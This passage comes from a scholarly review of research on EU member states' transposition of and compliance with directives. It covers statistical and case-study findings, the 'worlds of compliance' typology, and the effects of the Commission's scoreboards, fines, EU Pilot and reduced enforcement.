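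König and Luetgert found that states were less likely to notify any measures when governments had been in greater conflict at the directive's adoption. The chance of notification fell from about 84% to 79% when conflict was one standard deviation higher. They estimated conflict for whole policy sectors, such as agriculture, from the positions of governing parties, so the result does not show that the governments that disliked a directive were the ones that failed to notify.

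### Capacity and country

Statistical results for administrative capacity are among the least consistent. Steunenberg and Toshkov were surprised to find that states with more effective governments complied less well. Toshkov's study of the eight Central and Eastern European countries that joined the EU in 2004 shows how much the choice of measure matters. The World Bank's government effectiveness score accounted for 3% of the variation in their transposition backlogs, while the age of their civil service laws accounted for 42%. The 42% falls to 13% with a different date for Slovenia, whose civil servants had legal protection under the labour code long before the country had a civil service law.

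Differences between countries are large in the raw data. Portugal was late with 68% of the directives for which it reported any measures, and Sweden with 13%. König and Luetgert still found large differences after accounting for their other variables, with Portugal and Greece much later than those variables would imply. Thomson and colleagues found no country effects, but their dataset covered only about 20 directives, which would make such effects harder to detect. Steunenberg and Toshkov found that the newer members transposed the four directives no later than the older ones did, which is consistent with the good record Sedelmeier described.

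### Adding up the findings

The results are so mixed that almost any of the theories has a study to support it. In *Taking stock* (2010), Toshkov reviewed the whole statistical literature. Angelova and colleagues report that his review linked better compliance to efficient administration, parliamentary scrutiny and strong coordination, and worse compliance to federalism, corruption, domestic conflict and having more veto players and ministries. But Toshkov warned that many of the causal claims had weak support and that some contradicted each other once he considered all the studies. The data supported only relationships specific to a period, policy area, country or type of law, and he suspected that broad generalisations might be impossible to find.

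Angelova and colleagues were more optimistic. They collected statistical and qualitative journal articles published between 1996 and 2009 and sorted the variables into twelve theoretical arguments. For each argument, they counted how often the effect ran in the predicted direction, which would happen about half the time if the argument had no predictive value. They called a finding robust if the share was higher than chance could plausibly explain.

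| Argument | Case studies testing it | Statistical studies testing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low misfit helps | 11 | 9 | Robust in both |
| Few veto players and other institutional constraints help | 6 | 18 | Robust in both |
| Efficient administration helps | 7 | 11 | Robust in case studies, mixed in statistical studies |
| Monitoring and enforcement by the EU help | 4 | 5 | Robust in case studies only |
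| Monitoring and enforcement within the state help | 4 | 1 | Robust in case studies only |
| Agreement with the directive helps | 7 | 13 | Mixed or inconclusive |

The table does not show that enforcement theories are wrong. Only one statistical study had tested monitoring within the state, and Angelova and colleagues concluded that they needed more tests before drawing firm conclusions about enforcement. Studies had also mostly compared states under the same level of EU enforcement, which makes the effect of enforcement hard to detect.

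Case studies found the expected result in 57 of 60 tests (95%), compared with 87 of 126 (69%) in statistical studies. Interviews and documents may reveal mechanisms that crude indicators miss. Researchers may also pick countries where they expect a theory to work, or interpret an ambiguous history in its light. Angelova and colleagues found signs of such selection. Case studies of monitoring and enforcement concentrated on countries such as Germany, Ireland, Spain and the United Kingdom, where enforcement should matter because governments weigh the domestic advantages and disadvantages of complying. Because case studies confirm nearly every theory they are used to test, including theories that do less well elsewhere, they provide little help in choosing between them.

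The studies also overrepresent environmental and social policy, which were the focus of 22 of the 37. These fields have some of the highest rates of infringement. They account for about 12% of directives by the counts in Angelova and colleagues' table, although their text gives 6.4%. Agriculture and the internal market make up more than 60% of directives, but only eight studies covered either. No case study focused on Sweden, Finland, Austria, Portugal or Luxembourg, so the best and worst performers were often missing. Excluding them hides much of the variation that the theories are supposed to explain and can make a real effect look weaker than it is.

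The statistical figure of 69% is probably too high as well. Angelova and colleagues included only articles in peer-reviewed journals, and journals may be less likely to publish null results. Several articles also used the same data, so the 37 studies are not all independent tests.

Angelova and colleagues' method has two limits for forecasting. It counts only the direction of effects, so it treats König and Luetgert's change of one percentage point the same as an effect twenty times larger. It also handles interactions between factors poorly. Thomson and colleagues' central finding is that disagreement matters most when discretion is low, but Angelova and colleagues coded complicated interactions as unclear and excluded studies that tested only those. A "robust" effect is therefore one that usually has the expected sign, whatever its size.

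Results also depend on how broadly researchers define a theory. Angelova and colleagues counted national policies, interest group structures and the cost of change as measures of misfit, and found robust support for the misfit theory. They report that an earlier review of qualitative studies, by Toshkov and others, found little support for it, and that Mastenbroek concluded in 2005 that a good fit was neither necessary nor sufficient for smooth compliance. These conclusions can be compatible, because a factor can make delay more likely on average even if it does not determine the outcome in many individual cases.

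Börzel's more recent synthesis, *Why noncompliance* (2021), relies mainly on infringement data. She argues that non-compliance with EU law has declined since 1994, and that the voting power of member states, their administrative capacity and political controversy together explain both the decline and the remaining differences between countries and sectors. Like Steunenberg and Toshkov, she rejects the idea that the newer members are to blame. She finds that non-compliance is concentrated in areas where the EU seeks to protect citizens' rights.

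Her account treats capacity as central, although earlier statistical studies had found mixed evidence for it, and adds controversy, which most earlier researchers had overlooked. It also suggests that a state can reliably follow technical rules but not contentious ones. But infringement proceedings can fall because states comply more or because the Commission pursues fewer cases, so the decline in noncompliance is less certain than the count of proceedings suggests.

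### Fit and prediction

Toshkov's model fits its data best among these studies but is one of the least useful for forecasting. It accounted for 81% of the variation in eight countries' 2005 backlogs with only two variables: the vote for joining the EU in each country's referendum and the year its civil service law took effect. But an equation with an intercept and two coefficients can be adjusted a good deal to fit eight data points.

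His later figures can be used to test the equation. It uses only the referendum result and the date of the law, neither of which could change after 2005, so it would have ranked the eight countries in the same order in 2007. But Latvia went from second worst to second best, reducing its backlog from 40 directives to 11, while Hungary's rose from 12 to 19.

König and Luetgert reported how often their model classified cases correctly, which is more informative than a measure of fit. It correctly classified 93% of the cases in which a state notified something and 50% of those in which it did not, or roughly 86% overall. Always guessing that the state would notify would have been right more than 80% of the time. Among the cases with a notification, the model correctly classified 68% of the late ones and 53% of those on time, but it did badly with early ones. Its overall accuracy on timing was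 at least 55%, compared with 46% for always guessing "late". The model does better than these simple guesses, but it is far from accurate enough to predict with confidence what will happen to a single directive in a single country.

Kaeding reported a pseudo-R² of 0.35, which compares his model's fit with that of a model without explanatory variables and is not the share of variation in delays explained. He argued that his findings should extend beyond transport because transport was not exceptional, but he did not test them in another field. König and Luetgert counted their model's correct classifications on the same cases they had used to estimate it. Overfitting is a small risk with thousands of cases and a few dozen coefficients. The greater risk is that the relationships differ between periods or policies, as Toshkov suspected.

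A forecaster would also lack some of the information that these models use. König and Luetgert's predictors include the number of measures a state eventually notified and the share that went through parliament, which nobody knows when the EU adopts a directive. Two of Kaeding's strongest predictors were elections and transport accidents. An election early in the process was associated with much higher odds of a long delay, and one near the end with much lower odds. An accident that made headlines across Europe cut the odds of a long delay by about three quarters, presumably because it made inaction harder to defend. Accidents help to explain why some past delays were shorter, but a forecaster cannot know about them in advance.

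A fair test would use only what was known when the EU adopted each directive. Researchers could estimate a model on directives adopted up to 1998, forecast how states would handle those adopted from 1999 to 2002, and compare the model's accuracy with that of a simple benchmark, such as each country's past rate of delay. The benchmark would be hard to improve on in some comparisons, since it would distinguish Portugal from Sweden without any theory of why they differ.

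## Case studies of directives in practice

Notification dates do not show why a law was late, whether it is correct or whether employers obey it. To find out, researchers have to read the law and talk to the people who work with it. Falkner, Treib and colleagues (2005) did this in *Complying with Europe* for six labour law directives in the fifteen pre-2004 member states, a total of 90 cases.

The directives date from the 1990s and cover parental leave, working time, written information about employment conditions, and the protection of pregnant, young and part-time workers. The team studied documents and conducted more than 180 interviews with ministry officials, interest groups and labour inspectors. About twelve interviews per country, or two per case, is enough to reconstruct how a law came about but not to measure what happens in thousands of workplaces. Falkner (2003) pointed out in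 *Comparing Europeanisation Effects* that the project was unusual in covering every member state for each directive. It therefore avoided the selective choice of countries that weakens many case studies, but it covered only one field of law, in which governments, unions and employers often disagree.

Falkner and colleagues counted a transposition as complete only when the law was essentially correct, so a law passed on time with serious errors counted as late. Judging by the percentages in Toshkov's (2007) *In search of the worlds of compliance*, which broke down these delays by group of countries, only about a fifth of the 90 cases were complete by the deadline. Seventeen were still incomplete when the study ended. In König and Luetgert's notification data, 45% of cases were on time. The two datasets cover different directives, so the stricter standard may explain only part of the difference.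 Falkner and colleagues also concluded that the Commission had not been able to perform its control function adequately.

They then compared the 90 histories with the explanations in the literature and found that almost all of the explanations failed. Administrative coordination had weak explanatory power. *Worlds of compliance* (Falkner, Hartlapp and Treib, 2007) reports that even misfit and veto players explained little, and that the basic logic of these theories did not hold in some groups of countries. It calls them "sometimes-true theories" because a factor may matter a great deal in one group of countries and not at all in another.

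Suppose, for example, that six states are late with 80% of the directives their governing parties oppose and 20% of those they support, a difference of 60 percentage points. In the other nine states, the parties' views have no effect on lateness. A researcher who pools all fifteen will find a difference of 24 points, which is too small for the six states and too large for the nine.

### Three worlds of compliance

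Falkner and colleagues proposed grouping countries into three "worlds of compliance". Denmark, Finland and Sweden belong to the world of law observance, where the goal of complying usually outweighs domestic objections. Officials and politicians in these countries expect one another to follow EU law, and breaches are rare unless a directive conflicts with a basic national tradition. Sweden's punctuality in König and Luetgert's data fits this description. But the six labour directives caused the Nordic countries unusual trouble, and some of their delays were very long.

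In the world of domestic politics, governments weigh the costs and benefits of each directive. Austria, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom belonged to this group. These countries tend to transpose a directive on time if the main parties and interest groups accept it, and to resist it otherwise. Once the law exists, courts and authorities generally apply it. Germany's later defence in the whistleblower case, which blamed domestic politics, is consistent with this pattern.

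Falkner and colleagues placed France, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal, Ireland and Italy in the world of neglect, where the usual problem is that nobody starts work on a directive. Officials may have other priorities or assume that national standards are already better than the EU's. When the Commission intervenes, they may act quickly, but they often copy the directive's wording without adapting it to national conditions. Interviews with whistleblowers in Luxembourg suggested, however, that late transposition does not necessarily lead to poor application.

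Germany and Luxembourg both missed the deadline for the Whistleblower Directive and were both taken to court, so they look similar in a dataset of dates. Interviews can show whether a law is late because parties are fighting over it or because a ministry has not acted on it. This difference matters for a forecast because a warning letter may get an inactive ministry to start work but does not create a majority in a divided parliament.

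### The world of dead letters

*Three Worlds of Compliance or Four?* (Falkner and Treib, 2007) extended the research to the Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia, which had joined the EU in 2004. Some scholars expected new members to relax their compliance once the EU could no longer refuse them entry, or even to take revenge for the pressure it had put on them. Falkner and Treib studied one directive on working time and two on equal treatment at work in each country, twelve cases in all.

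All four countries transposed the working time directive on time and essentially correctly, but after fierce political arguments. Slovakia's centre-right government used every exemption available and let employers negotiate flexible hours without a union. The Czech Republic's centre-left government sided with the unions and rejected employers' demands for more flexibility. Slovenia's government compromised with both sides. "Essentially correct" is somewhat generous, because most of the four had not complied with court rulings that count on-call duty as working time. Falkner and Treib set these breaches aside, partly because many older member states had not complied either and the EU was revising the directive.

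A domestic veto blocked the Czech government's attempt to pass a comprehensive anti-discrimination law. The Christian democrats, who were in the governing coalition, delayed the bill, and the lower house approved it only in early 2006, after several failed attempts. The conservative-dominated Senate then rejected it. Overruling the Senate required an absolute majority in the lower house, which the coalition could not assemble. The country was left with provisions scattered across many laws and no proper equality body to help victims. Yet the government had kept trying for almost two years after joining the EU, which is evidence against the revenge theory.

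Overall, the four countries transposed these directives considerably better than the older members did. Most of the deadlines fell before the four joined, when the EU had the most leverage over them. But application was much worse. Many employees worked longer than the law allowed because they needed the money, and employers avoided hiring young women who might become pregnant.

Falkner and Treib trace these failures mainly to weak enforcement within each country. Employees often did not know their rights or feared losing their jobs if they complained. Only 17% of employees in Hungary and 22% in the Czech Republic belonged to a union, compared with around 80% in Denmark and Sweden. Czech labour cases could take three years to reach a first ruling. Labour inspectors concentrated on accidents and undeclared work, and many had a technical background and little expertise in working time or discrimination.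 Relying on complaints works especially poorly against excessive overtime, because the employees the law protects may want the extra hours.

Falkner and Treib called this combination of contested transposition and poor application the "world of dead letters" and moved Ireland and Italy into it.

| World | Transposition | Application | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law observance | Usually on time and correct | Usually effective | Denmark, Finland, Sweden |
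| Domestic politics | Depends on whether parties and interest groups accept the directive | Usually effective | Austria, Belgium, Germany, Netherlands, Spain, UK |
| Transposition neglect | Often nothing happens until the Commission intervenes | Mixed | France, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal |
| Dead letters | As in domestic politics | Systematically poor | Ireland, Italy, Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia, Slovenia |

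The new category captures a problem that dates alone would have hidden, since the four new members would have looked exemplary. But it rests on twelve cases in two closely related fields, both of which depend on individual employees to claim their rights. Rules that authorities apply directly to a few large firms might be implemented better in the same countries. Adding a category and reassigning two countries after seeing new evidence also improves the typology's fit, but doesn't show that it can make accurate predictions.

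### Toshkov's test

Toshkov turned the original three-world typology into statistically testable predictions. The Nordic countries should have the fewest overdue directives and the neglect group the most. Results should vary most in the domestic politics group, where they depend on the politics of each directive. Parties and veto players should affect transposition in that group but not in the other two.

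He began with the 90 cases, in which the Nordic countries completed about 39% of their transpositions by the deadline, the domestic politics group 20% and the neglect group 13%. This is the expected order, but with so few cases the differences could be due to chance. The domestic politics group caught up with the Nordic countries after about two years and then began to overtake them. Falkner, Hartlapp and colleagues (2007) defended the typology in a reply, *In Search of the Worlds of Compliance*. In a shorter version, they argued that this pattern was to be expected, because a new government or a complaint from an interest group becomes more likely as time passes, while the remaining Nordic cases involved exceptional problems.

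Toshkov then used the Commission's annual reports for 1998 to 2005, which list how many directives each state had failed to transpose in each policy sector. The average was 6.1 for the Nordic countries, 7.7 for the domestic politics group (in which he included Ireland and Italy) and 10.1 for the neglect group. The groups again ranked as expected, but which differences were statistically significant depended on the model.

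The more distinctive predictions failed. Results varied most in the neglect group, with a standard deviation of 9.1, compared with 7.6 in the domestic politics group and 6.8 in the Nordic countries. Groups with higher averages usually vary more, but the prediction still fails when each standard deviation is divided by its group's average, because the Nordic countries then vary most. Neither the ideology of the leading governing party nor the number of veto players had a significant effect in any group.

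Toshkov also looked for evidence of the culture that supposedly sets the Nordic countries apart. In the European Social Survey, trust in other people separated the three groups of countries fairly well, but respect for the law did not. Italians and Greeks agreed most strongly that people should always obey the law. Falkner and colleagues answered that their interviews had revealed a culture among the officials who handle EU law, which the public may not share, and that people may demand obedience most where they see rules broken most often. Both points are plausible, but Toshkov noted that they qualified the theory in this way only after the data had contradicted it.

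Some of their other objections are stronger. Annual totals for a whole policy sector average out the differences between directives, and the prediction about variation concerns those differences. Whether a social democrat leads the government is also a poor indicator of who opposes a particular directive. Toshkov's data were therefore poorly suited to detecting the mechanism, and his null results are only moderate evidence against it.

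Falkner and colleagues also insist that the typology describes how governments transpose directives, not how well they do it. Much of Toshkov's evidence therefore doesn't count against the typology, but this also makes it less useful for forecasting. His test supports only a rough ranking of the groups, and each country's own record is a better guide than that ranking. Spain, for instance, had the same average number of overdue directives as Finland, although the typology places them in different worlds.

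### When practice departs from the law

Only a small minority of member states send the Commission the results of their own evaluations of EU laws, according to the OECD's *Securing impact through monitoring and implementation*. This is one reason evidence on application is scarce. Researchers have therefore turned to reports that the Commission orders from consultancies, whose experts assess both a country's law and its administrative practice, provision by provision.

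Zhelyazkova, Kaya and Schrama used such assessments in *Decoupling practical and legal compliance* (2016) to compare law and practice in 27 member states and four policy areas. They found that practice departed from the law when policymakers could not steer those who had to carry it out, whether or not the policymakers supported the directive, so political support alone does not ensure that a rule is applied. Enforcement theory suggests a different explanation, that a government that dislikes a directive may pass a correct law to avoid punishment and then let authorities ignore it.

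Zhelyazkova and Thomann (2021), in *'I did it my way'*, examined 277 pairings of a directive with a member state and recorded whether experts had found no practical problems, one major problem or several. For a state that, on balance, neither adds nor removes rules and makes them neither stricter nor laxer, their simplest model implies a chance of about 56% that the experts found no problem, 26% that they found one and 18% that they found several. Even states that stay close to a directive's text therefore often have problems applying it.

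Correct transposition mainly helps prevent the worst failures of application. In the full model, a state that transposes every provision correctly has less than half the odds of having several problems rather than none, compared with a similar state that transposes 80% correctly. The two states' odds of having a single major problem do not differ significantly. Each additional minister involved in transposition raises the odds of either outcome by about 39%. Government effectiveness and the government's support for the EU had no statistically significant effect. If application fails for lack of capacity, as the 2016 study suggests, the cause may be difficulty coordinating several ministries more than the general quality of the civil service.

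States that added more rules when they wrote a directive into national law had more problems in practice, while those that set stricter or more precise requirements had fewer. Poland and Spain each introduced three kinds of fine for companies that transport illegal immigrants, which left it unclear when each one applied. France, by contrast, went beyond a gender equality directive by specifying how employers and employees must negotiate over the pay gap. The model's estimated chance of no practical problems is 29% when a state adds an average of two rules per provision and 74% when it removes two, though few states went that far in either direction.

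Schrama and Zhelyazkova (2018), in *'You can't have one without the other'*, tested on 24 directives in 24 states whether organised citizens can close the gap by monitoring the authorities. Application improved only where active membership in relevant organisations was combined with regular government consultation of them. Their estimates imply that consultation helps only where more than about 2% of people are active in such groups, and in most eastern member states the figure was below 1%. Even the combination made no significant difference in states with weak administrations. Outside pressure therefore seems to work best on authorities that are able to respond to it, so it may not be able to replace administrative capacity.

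*When Practice Goes beyond Legislators' Expectations* (Zhelyazkova, Kaya and Schrama, 2018) found that authorities often apply a directive more fully than national law requires, especially where the public supports EU policy in that field or where the national rules are incomplete or ambiguous. When Latvia transposed a directive on air pollution, it left out a condition, so its authorities could ban all pollutants in sensitive areas without having to monitor whether emissions had reached a critical level. Someone who checked only the text of the national law would have recorded the omission but missed that it made the directive easier to apply.

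All of these findings depend on what the consultants noticed. In Zhelyazkova and Thomann's full model, each additional page that a report devotes to a country is associated with about 16% higher odds of several recorded problems. Longer reports may uncover more problems, or countries with more problems may need more pages. More than half of the directives in both datasets concern justice and home affairs, such as asylum and immigration, where public authorities carry out most of the requirements. The results may therefore be a poor guide to directives that private firms have to carry out.

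## What happened when EU monitoring and penalties changed

Most statistical studies of transposition compared states under the same EU enforcement, but the EU has changed its enforcement several times since the 1990s. The European Commission began publishing scoreboards of untransposed directives, and a new treaty article allowed faster fines. The Commission also started holding informal talks before opening formal cases, and it opened far fewer formal cases after 2004. In the formula for keeping a commitment, a scoreboard raises the loss of reputation and a fine raises the penalty, while a less active Commission makes both less likely.

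None of these changes was an experiment, so a before-and-after comparison is convincing only if little else changed at the same time, or if some states or kinds of breach were not affected by the change and can serve as a control group.

### Scoreboards

The Commission ranks member states by their transposition deficit, the share of single market directives past their deadline for which a state has not notified complete transposition. It also marks each state green, yellow or red on several indicators. This publicizes missing laws more than it helps detect them, because the Commission already knows from the notifications which laws are missing. In 2002 national leaders set a target that no directive should be two or more years overdue, and in 2007 they set a 1% limit on the deficit. In 2011 the Commission proposed lowering the limit to 0.5%.

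According to the European Commission, the average deficit was 1.1% in December 2025, up from 0.8% a year earlier. Thirteen states met the 1% target, down from 22 the year before.

The 1.1% deficit understates how often states miss deadlines, because it covers all 1,022 directives on the scoreboard, and every state has transposed 971 of these, many long ago. For the seven directives with deadlines in the three months before the count, the deficit was 61.9%, or about 117 missing transpositions, more than a third of the scoreboard's total of 316. The average therefore depends heavily on how many deadlines fall shortly before the count. States had 33 single market directives to transpose in the latest period and 21 in the one before, so the deficit could have risen even if governments transposed directives as quickly as before.

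The scoreboard is a weak test of whether publicity works. It covers every member state, so there is no unranked group for comparison. In the decade when leaders set the targets, the EU also admitted twelve new members and introduced new fines, and any of these three changes could have affected the deficit.

The 1% limit allows a slightly better test, because governments that cared about meeting it should have tried hardest to stay below it when they were only just below. Yet most of the states that were close to the limit in 2024 had exceeded it a year later, which suggests that the target has little effect on its own. Publicity may do more to reduce embarrassingly long delays. The number of states with a directive two or more years overdue fell from 18 to 12 in the same year, but fines and formal proceedings also put pressure on those states.

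### Fines

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 first allowed the Court of Justice to fine a member state, but only if the state had failed to comply with an earlier judgment. Falkner (2016) found that the Commission had been slow to use this power and that the Court had imposed comparatively few penalties. She concluded from three cases that the EU used fines strategically and in varied ways. These cases can show how governments behave once they face a fine, but not how many others complied to avoid one.

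Article 260(3), which the Lisbon Treaty added in 2009, lets the Court impose a fine in its first judgment when a member state has failed to make a required notification. This fine cannot exceed the amount the European Commission proposes, but the Court can exceed the proposed amount after a second referral. The Commission noted in April 2026 that the Court had done so in recent years.

The Commission seldom took such cases to judgment in the first decade. At the end of 2018 it had 758 open cases of late transposition, but it had referred only nine to the Court under Article 260(3) that year, according to EIPA's *Sharpening the Teeth of the Infringement Procedure*. The states it took to court all transposed during the proceedings, and the Commission withdrew the cases. The Court first applied the article in July 2019, in a case against Belgium.

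The timing suggests that governments responded to the threat of a fine. But some of these laws may already have been before parliament, and we do not know how quickly similar states would have acted without a referral.

The withdrawals also created a loophole, because a government could wait until the Commission sued, pass the law and pay nothing. A lump sum for past delay gives a state a reason to act sooner than a daily payment that starts only with the judgment. In 2017 the Commission decided to request both in every such case. The lump sum has this effect only if the Commission continues with the case after the state has passed its law. The Commission did so over the Whistleblower Directive, and the Court fined five states in March 2025 even though every member state had a law in place by June 2024.

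It is less clear whether states became more punctual. In König and Luetgert's data for directives from 1986 to 2002, 45% of cases were on time. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Enforcing EU law* (2024), states missed 5,902 of 20,076 transposition deadlines between 2012 and 2023, so they met about 71%. In 2025 the Commission opened 370 cases over the 36 directives due that year. If each directive applied to all 27 states, the states met about 62% of the deadlines.

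These figures are not good evidence of whether fines work. König and Luetgert's strict definition of lateness makes the earlier period look worse. Most of the years from 2012 to 2023 came before the first judgment under Article 260(3). The lower figure for 2025 comes from a period when the Court was imposing fines, but that year's directives may have been unusually difficult. Since the 2019 judgment, the Commission has also applied a stricter standard, treating a notification without sufficient explanation as no notification, so the number of late cases can rise even if governments act no differently.

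Another approach is to compare different kinds of breach. Article 260(3) covers missing notifications but not badly drafted laws, so if the fines matter, cases over missed deadlines should settle earlier than others. The auditors' figures for the 7,653 cases that the Commission opened and closed between 2012 and 2023 fit this prediction:

| Stage at which the Commission closed the case | Missed deadlines | Other cases | All cases |
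|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of formal notice | 77% | 66% | 74% |
| Reasoned opinion | 21% | 27% | 23% |
| Referral to the Court or later | 2% | 8% | 3% |

But missed deadlines are easier to resolve. A government that has passed no law can hardly dispute the breach and can end the case by passing one, whereas a government accused of drafting a law badly may believe the law is correct. The gap could therefore have existed before 2009, and a proper test would check whether it widened afterwards. The "other" group also includes some incomplete notifications, which makes the comparison less exact.

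The Commission may close a case even if the breach continues, so a closed case does not always mean that the state complied. The few disputes that reach a judgment can last for years. According to the European Commission, in December 2025 states were taking 64 months on average to comply with Court rulings on the single market, twice as long as five years earlier. The auditors found that some states had paid fines for several years without correcting the breach. Some governments would therefore rather pay than comply, but these are the most stubborn cases, so they are not evidence that fines fail in general.

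Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway offer a rough comparison. They must also transpose single market directives and have their own scoreboard, but the EFTA Court, which hears cases against them, cannot fine them. According to the EFTA Surveillance Authority, their average deficit was 1.0% in December 2025, slightly lower than the EU's, and 0.9% in May 2026. However, their overdue directives were 22 months late on average, compared with 9.7 months in the EU. This would make sense if fines did little to help states meet deadlines but prevented very long delays. The evidence is thin, since the three countries had only 24 late directives between them, and Norway's six account for about half of the difference in delay.

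### EU Pilot

In 2008 the Commission introduced EU Pilot, an informal dialogue with a government about a suspected breach before any formal case. The government was supposed to offer a solution within 70 days. The Commission began with some member states and later used the dialogue systematically. Since 2017 the Commission has used EU Pilot, which it now calls the pre-infringement dialogue, only where it considers the dialogue useful.

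Cheruvu and Fjelstul studied EU Pilot as a form of pretrial bargaining. Some breaches are accidental, because a government has misread a rule or lacks the administrative capacity to carry it out. If a monitor can settle these breaches before going to court, it has more time for deliberate ones. This reasoning is close to the management theory. Cheruvu and Fjelstul describe their findings as encouraging evidence that international institutions can make such bargaining more efficient.

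EU Pilot started at different times in different states, so researchers can compare states in the scheme with those that had not yet joined. They cannot do this with the scoreboard. The comparison would be misleading if the first states to join were also the most cooperative.

Most dialogues end without a formal case. The Commission counted 68% as resolved in 2012, 75% in 2014 and 2015, and 72% in 2016, according to its *Monitoring the application of European Union law 2016 Annual Report*. The auditors put the share at 74% for 2012 to 2023. The Commission is also starting more dialogues. It opened 255 between January and November 2025, compared with 168 in 2024, and 75% of those it closed led to no formal case, according to its *Enforcement tools*.

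These rates do not show that dialogue works without penalties, because each government knows that a formal case may follow. They also leave out how long dialogues take, which was 28.4 months on average in 2023. The Commission exceeded its one-year limit for deciding whether to open a formal case on 84% of the complaints that went through EU Pilot and 30% of the others, although it may have sent the harder complaints to EU Pilot.

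An informal stage before a formal case can give more time to a government that does not intend to comply. The auditors describe a complaint from December 2012 that France was breaching EU citizens' right to move freely. The Commission opened an informal dialogue five months later and closed it in January 2015 without solving the problem. It did not start a formal case until July 2019, and France changed its rules in May 2021.

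### The fall in cases after 2004

The number of formal cases rose for decades and then fell sharply. *Where Have the Guardians Gone?* (Kelemen and Pavone, 2022) documents the change up to 2019. The 2023 figures come from DevelopmentAid's *Commission enforcement of EU law in 2023 brings benefits to people*, and the 2025 figures from *In 2025, the EU launched 552 infringement procedures and referred 71 cases* (Bonini, 2026).

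| Year | Member states | New cases | New cases per state | Referrals to the Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 9 | 95 | 11 | 15 |
| 2004 | 25 | 1,952 | 78 | 259 |
| Lowest after 2004 (up to 2019) | 28 | 643 (2018) | 23 | 34 (2016) |
| 2023 | 27 | 529 | 20 | 82 |
| 2025 | 27 | 552 | 20 | 71 |

Referrals have roughly doubled since their low point but remain below a third of the 2004 figure, and new cases have not recovered. The 2004 peak may be partly misleading, because ten countries joined the EU that year and had to notify the Commission of the laws that transposed existing directives. But Kelemen and Pavone also found a steep fall in the cases that the Commission opens at its discretion, which exclude those it opens automatically over missing notifications.

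Kelemen and Pavone argue that the Commission deliberately enforced less, which they call forbearance, to keep governments' support for its legislative proposals. They interviewed 24 people, 17 of them Commission insiders. More than half a dozen officials told the same story about José Manuel Barroso, who became Commission president in November 2004. Heads of government kept confronting him about infringement cases he had not known of, and he took wheeled luggage full of briefings on infringements to their meetings. He then brought enforcement under closer political control, and the Commission introduced EU Pilot although most of its civil servants opposed it.

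They also test three other explanations:

- **States complied more.** The EU had been passing fewer laws since the late 1980s, but only gradually, which does not fit a sudden fall after 2004. Complaints to the Commission reached record levels after the new members joined.
- **Private lawsuits replaced the Commission's cases.** Hofmann argues that the Commission encouraged people to enforce EU law through national courts, and cases of this kind increased strongly. Kelemen and Pavone reply that both kinds of enforcement had grown together for decades before 2004.
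- **The Commission concentrated on important cases.** If so, the Court should have sent more of them to its larger panels of judges, which hear the most significant cases, but it did not. The Commission's success rate also stayed at about 90%, although a rate that high had little room to rise.

The interviews are strong evidence that Barroso wanted fewer conflicts with governments, but weaker evidence of how much of the fall this caused, because Kelemen and Pavone chose people with inside knowledge, who were recalling events from up to two decades earlier. EU Pilot offers a further test because the Commission introduced it and later made it optional. Discretionary cases fell while it was compulsory and recovered only partly afterwards. Kelemen and Pavone see the incomplete recovery as a sign of a deeper political change. But when the Commission made EU Pilot optional in January 2017, it also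 announced that it would focus on the most serious breaches, which would also have kept the numbers down.

Condinanzi, Alberti and Burelli (2022), in *The Watchdog is Still Watching*, question whether the Commission has loosened its control at all. Condinanzi coordinates a national office that works to resolve infringement proceedings, so he knows the process well but sees it from a government's perspective.

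There is good evidence that the Commission reduced enforcement, but little on how this affected compliance. The enforcement theory predicts that breaches rise when enforcement falls, which is hard to test because breaches are hard to measure. Complaints rose after 2004, but ten new members would have produced more complaints even if no government had changed its behaviour. Late transposition is easy to measure, but the Commission continued to open those cases automatically, so enforcement changed least there. Enforcement fell mainly in cases over incorrect laws and bad application, where the main annual record is the Commission's own case numbers, which depend partly on how actively it enforces.

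### Half the cases, the same compliance

The number of infringement cases is a good measure of breaches only if the Commission pursues a constant share of breaches. In Koenig and Maeder's model, the Commission avoids cases that too few other governments would support.

Suppose countries A and B each commit 100 breaches a year. In the first year, the Commission opens 50 cases against each. It then decides to avoid disputes over rules that many governments dislike, and most of B's breaches concern such rules. In the second year, it opens 40 cases against A and 10 against B.

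The total number of cases has halved, from 100 to 50, although each country still commits 100 breaches. A also appears to break the law four times as often as B. Suppose B notices that fewer of its breaches are being pursued and commits 150 in the third year. If the Commission still pursues a tenth of B's breaches, it opens 15 cases against B and 40 against A. Cases have then fallen by 45% since the first year, while breaches have risen by 25%.

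The share of breaches that the Commission pursues has varied. The auditors found that it took up 27% of eligible complaints in 2012 and 5% in 2023. The complaints may have been weaker, but the Commission had also changed its policy. It announced in *Monitoring the application of European Union law* that it would close cases "when it considers this appropriate from a policy point of view". In December 2025 it had 664 single market cases open, not counting late transposition, which was 21% fewer than five years earlier. The Commission attributes the fall to greater use of informal dialogue, not to better compliance.

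This is a further reason to doubt Börzel's conclusion that non-compliance has declined, although it does not show that compliance got worse.

Counts of cases over missed deadlines are more reliable, because the Commission opens these cases by default. Of the 373 cases it opened between January and July 2025, 256 concerned incomplete transposition, according to the European Commission's *Simplification, Implementation and Enforcement* (2025). But even these counts depend on how many deadlines states face. In December 2025, the Commission had 576 late-transposition cases open over single market directives, 15% more than a year earlier, but states had 57% more of these directives to transpose in that period.

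Outsiders also depend on the Commission to publish the figures. The European Parliament's *Monitoring the application of European Union law in 2023, 2024 and 2025* (2026) criticised the Commission for not publishing an annual monitoring report for 2024, after doing so for more than 40 years. The Parliament still had totals for that year, which showed that new cases rose from 528 to 567 while closed cases fell from 1,030 to 535. It also asked the Commission to publish its criteria for choosing cases and to report when it decides not to act on a suspected breach. With that information, researchers could begin to tell whether a drop in cases reflects fewer breaches or less enforcement.

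## How member states treat non-binding EU acts

Researchers use the term soft law for EU acts that no state has to follow, such as recommendations, guidelines and guides. Hartlapp, in *Soft law implementation in the EU multilevel system*, cites an estimate that soft law made up about 12% of the EU legislation in force in the early 2000s, not counting the many soft law acts that the EU does not officially classify.

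Researchers have much less evidence on soft law than on directives. Non-binding acts seldom have deadlines from which to measure delay, and states usually don't have to report what they did with them.

### Recommendations inside directives

Some soft law appears within directives, as recommendations alongside the binding standards. Falkner and colleagues studied how states treated such provisions in the six labour law directives. According to Hartlapp, who worked on that study, states wrote non-binding standards into national law in over half of the cases. This seems high, given that only about a fifth of the same cases met the deadline for the binding standards.

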